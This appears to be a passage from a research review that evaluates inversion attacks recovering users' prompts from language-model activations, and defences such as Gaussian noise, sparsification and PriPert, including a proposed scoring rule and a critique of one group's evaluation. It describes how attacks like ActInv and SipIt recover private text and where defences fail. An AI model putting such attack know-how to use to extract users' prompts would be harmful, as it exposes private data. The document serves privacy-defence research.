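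The simplified attack fails on ordinary words too, so these scores don't show that personal details are hard to recover. It leaves out the full search for embeddings and the check of candidates from the whole vocabulary. In either version, it recovered less of the prompts than the 2.64% of Wikipedia text recovered by always guessing one common token, so any defence tested against it would seem to work.

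The lower F1 after refinement may be due to the smaller sample or to the refinement itself. Thornton and colleagues describe refinement in their main text as picking tokens whose activations match better, but in their appendix as picking tokens to which a language model assigns higher probability. The latter would favour common words over names and numbers.

The labels are also imperfect. A program finds the details using fixed rules, and it can count a match on only part of an address, such as "308" or "Lane". It found personal details in 8.46% of the harmless prompts, which were supposed to have none. Real users may mention such details more or less often than the invented users do. Running ActInv or the full attack by Qu and colleagues on these prompts would still show whether personal details leak more or less than the words around them.

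### The rule in *LLM-Attack Suite*

*LLM-Attack Suite* sets out a procedure meant to prevent such mistakes. The evaluator first records the model and its defence, the text, the score, the controls, and the attacker's position, observations, knowledge and computation limit. A fair comparison changes one of these items and keeps the rest fixed.

The evaluator then runs every applicable attack and calculates how far the best one beats the guesser:

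$$L = \max_a\ 100\,\big[\,U(\hat{p}_a, n_a) - p_{0,a}\,\big].$$

Here $\hat{p}_a$ is the share of $n_a$ tokens that attack $a$ recovers, and $p_{0,a}$ is the guesser's share. $U$ is the Wilson upper bound, a cautious estimate of how high the true recovery rate could be, given the sample size:

$$U(\hat{p}, n) = \frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 2.5392.$$

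For the Wikipedia text above, the attack recovered 63.25% of 3,072 tokens. Subtracting the guesser's 2.64% from the upper bound of 65.43% gives an excess of 62.79 points.

A defence passes if it meets three conditions:

1. The largest excess is at most one percentage point.
2. The evidence includes at least three runs with different random seeds.
3. The same family of attacks has an excess above one point when there is no defence.

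Without the control in the third condition, a defence could pass because the attack never worked, so it gets the verdict "insufficient evidence" instead of a pass. The evaluator also publishes a list of the attacks that nobody ran. $L$ is a maximum, so testing another attack can raise it but never lower it, which makes testing few attacks the easiest way to pass.

A defence can also look good because the attack was badly rebuilt. Politis and Pappas therefore ran their version of BiSR and the original program on the same inputs, and the two agreed on all 3,072 paired predictions. Fan, Wang and colleagues describe no such check for the classifier of Luo and colleagues, which scored less than half as high in their comparison as it had originally.

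### Where the rule falls short

The Wilson formula assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from one document share a context, and an error at one position can cause another at the next. If the results for any two tokens in a 32-token document have a correlation of 0.1, 3,072 tokens provide only as much information as about 750 independent ones, and the margin of error should be twice as wide. When Politis and Pappas repeated their analysis with whole documents as the unit, no verdict changed. But after 20 training steps with noise of 15, the interval for the excess ran from 0.47 to 1.35 points, so the data were compatible with either verdict. Politis and Pappas describe the rule as a screening convention, not a privacy guarantee.

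If the sample is too small, an effective defence can fail the test and a useless attack can pass the control. On source code, where the guesser scores 20.31%, an attack that did no better than guessing on 3,072 tokens would have an excess of 1.90 points, and the defence would fail. Bringing that excess below one point takes nearly 11,000 tokens. In the control, a useless attack on 768 tokens of code has an excess of 3.91 points, so it counts as working without the defence. *LLM-Attack Suite* therefore recommends that readers also inspect the raw recovery rates.

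The rule also doesn't account for utility. The fixed random map that compressed GPT-2's activations to 64 numbers passed after 100 training steps, with an excess of 0.20 points, even though it kept the model from learning much and was tested against an attacker who didn't know about it.

Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always strengthen it, so the original attack should be tested too. When Politis and Pappas rescaled the activations to account for noise in one test, recovery during training rose from 11.46% to 13.67%, but recovery during inference fell from 21.65% to 13.09%.

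### Fan and colleagues' evaluation under these tests

The table applies these tests to the evaluation by Fan and colleagues, and also covers its treatment of utility and the recovery of sensitive details. The last row is about studies by other groups.

| Test | Gaussian noise | Sparsification | PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack works without the defence | Met | Met | Met |
| Answers graded without a defence | Not met | Not met | Not met |
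| Defences compared at equal utility | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Attacker adapted to the defence | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Exact recovery of sensitive details | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Independent tests | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |

ActInv recovers nearly all of the text from an undefended model, so its lower scores on defended models are a real effect of the defences. Fan and colleagues give no guessing baseline, which matters only where recovery is almost zero. Against PriPert at a ratio of 0.9 on Qwen3-0.6B, ActInv's precision on AlpacaEval is 3.45%. If we treat precision as token recovery over about 28,900 tokens, the upper bound on recovery is 3.7%. PriPert would then be within the limit of one point above guessing if a guesser scored at least 2.7%, which it could plausibly do by always guessing the same common token. At a ratio of 0.7, where precision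 is 18%, PriPert would clearly fail.

Comparing the published grades at equal utility puts PriPert well ahead of both simpler defences. But Fan and colleagues mostly compare the defences at equal ratios, and they report no grades for Qwen3-30B under noise. Their text also gives average grades of 3.53 and 3.16 for PriPert's two lightest settings on Qwen3-0.6B, while their table gives 3.22 and 3.11. The five individual grades agree with the table.

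The lack of an adaptive attacker matters more for PriPert than for the other two defences. An attacker who knows about a defence can still run an attack that ignores it, so if such an attack succeeds, the defence is weak. ActInv recovers most of the text despite noise of 0.1, or with half of the entries set to zero, and no adaptive test is needed to confirm those weaknesses. When the same attack fails, it gives much weaker evidence that a defence works, and the evidence for PriPert consists of such failures. Fan and colleagues count ActInv as adaptive because it uses cosine distance, but that distance doesn't ignore the zeros.

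Their choice of attacks also leaves gaps. They tested noise only against ActInv and SipIt, and never tested SipIt against sparsification or PriPert. SipIt is the attack most worth adapting to those two defences, because it tests tokens directly.

Fan and colleagues don't report how often whole documents were recovered exactly, and they don't score sensitive details separately, although they already had labels for the private information in iCliniq, which makes up about 4% of its tokens. At a ratio of 0.9 on Qwen3-0.6B, ActInv's recall on iCliniq is 4.39%. Even recall this low doesn't rule out that the attacker recovered all of the private information and almost nothing else. This is unlikely, but scoring the labelled tokens separately would settle it.

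Other groups have tested noise and sparsification with different models and attacks. They agree with Fan and colleagues that most of the text stays readable under light noise. Their sparsification results match those of Fan and colleagues less closely. Politis and Pappas still recovered about a quarter of the tokens when the client kept a tenth of the entries, but Gu and colleagues found that sparsification did little harm to a retrained model's answers. None of these groups repeated the original experiments on Qwen3 or Falcon3, and none tested PriPert.
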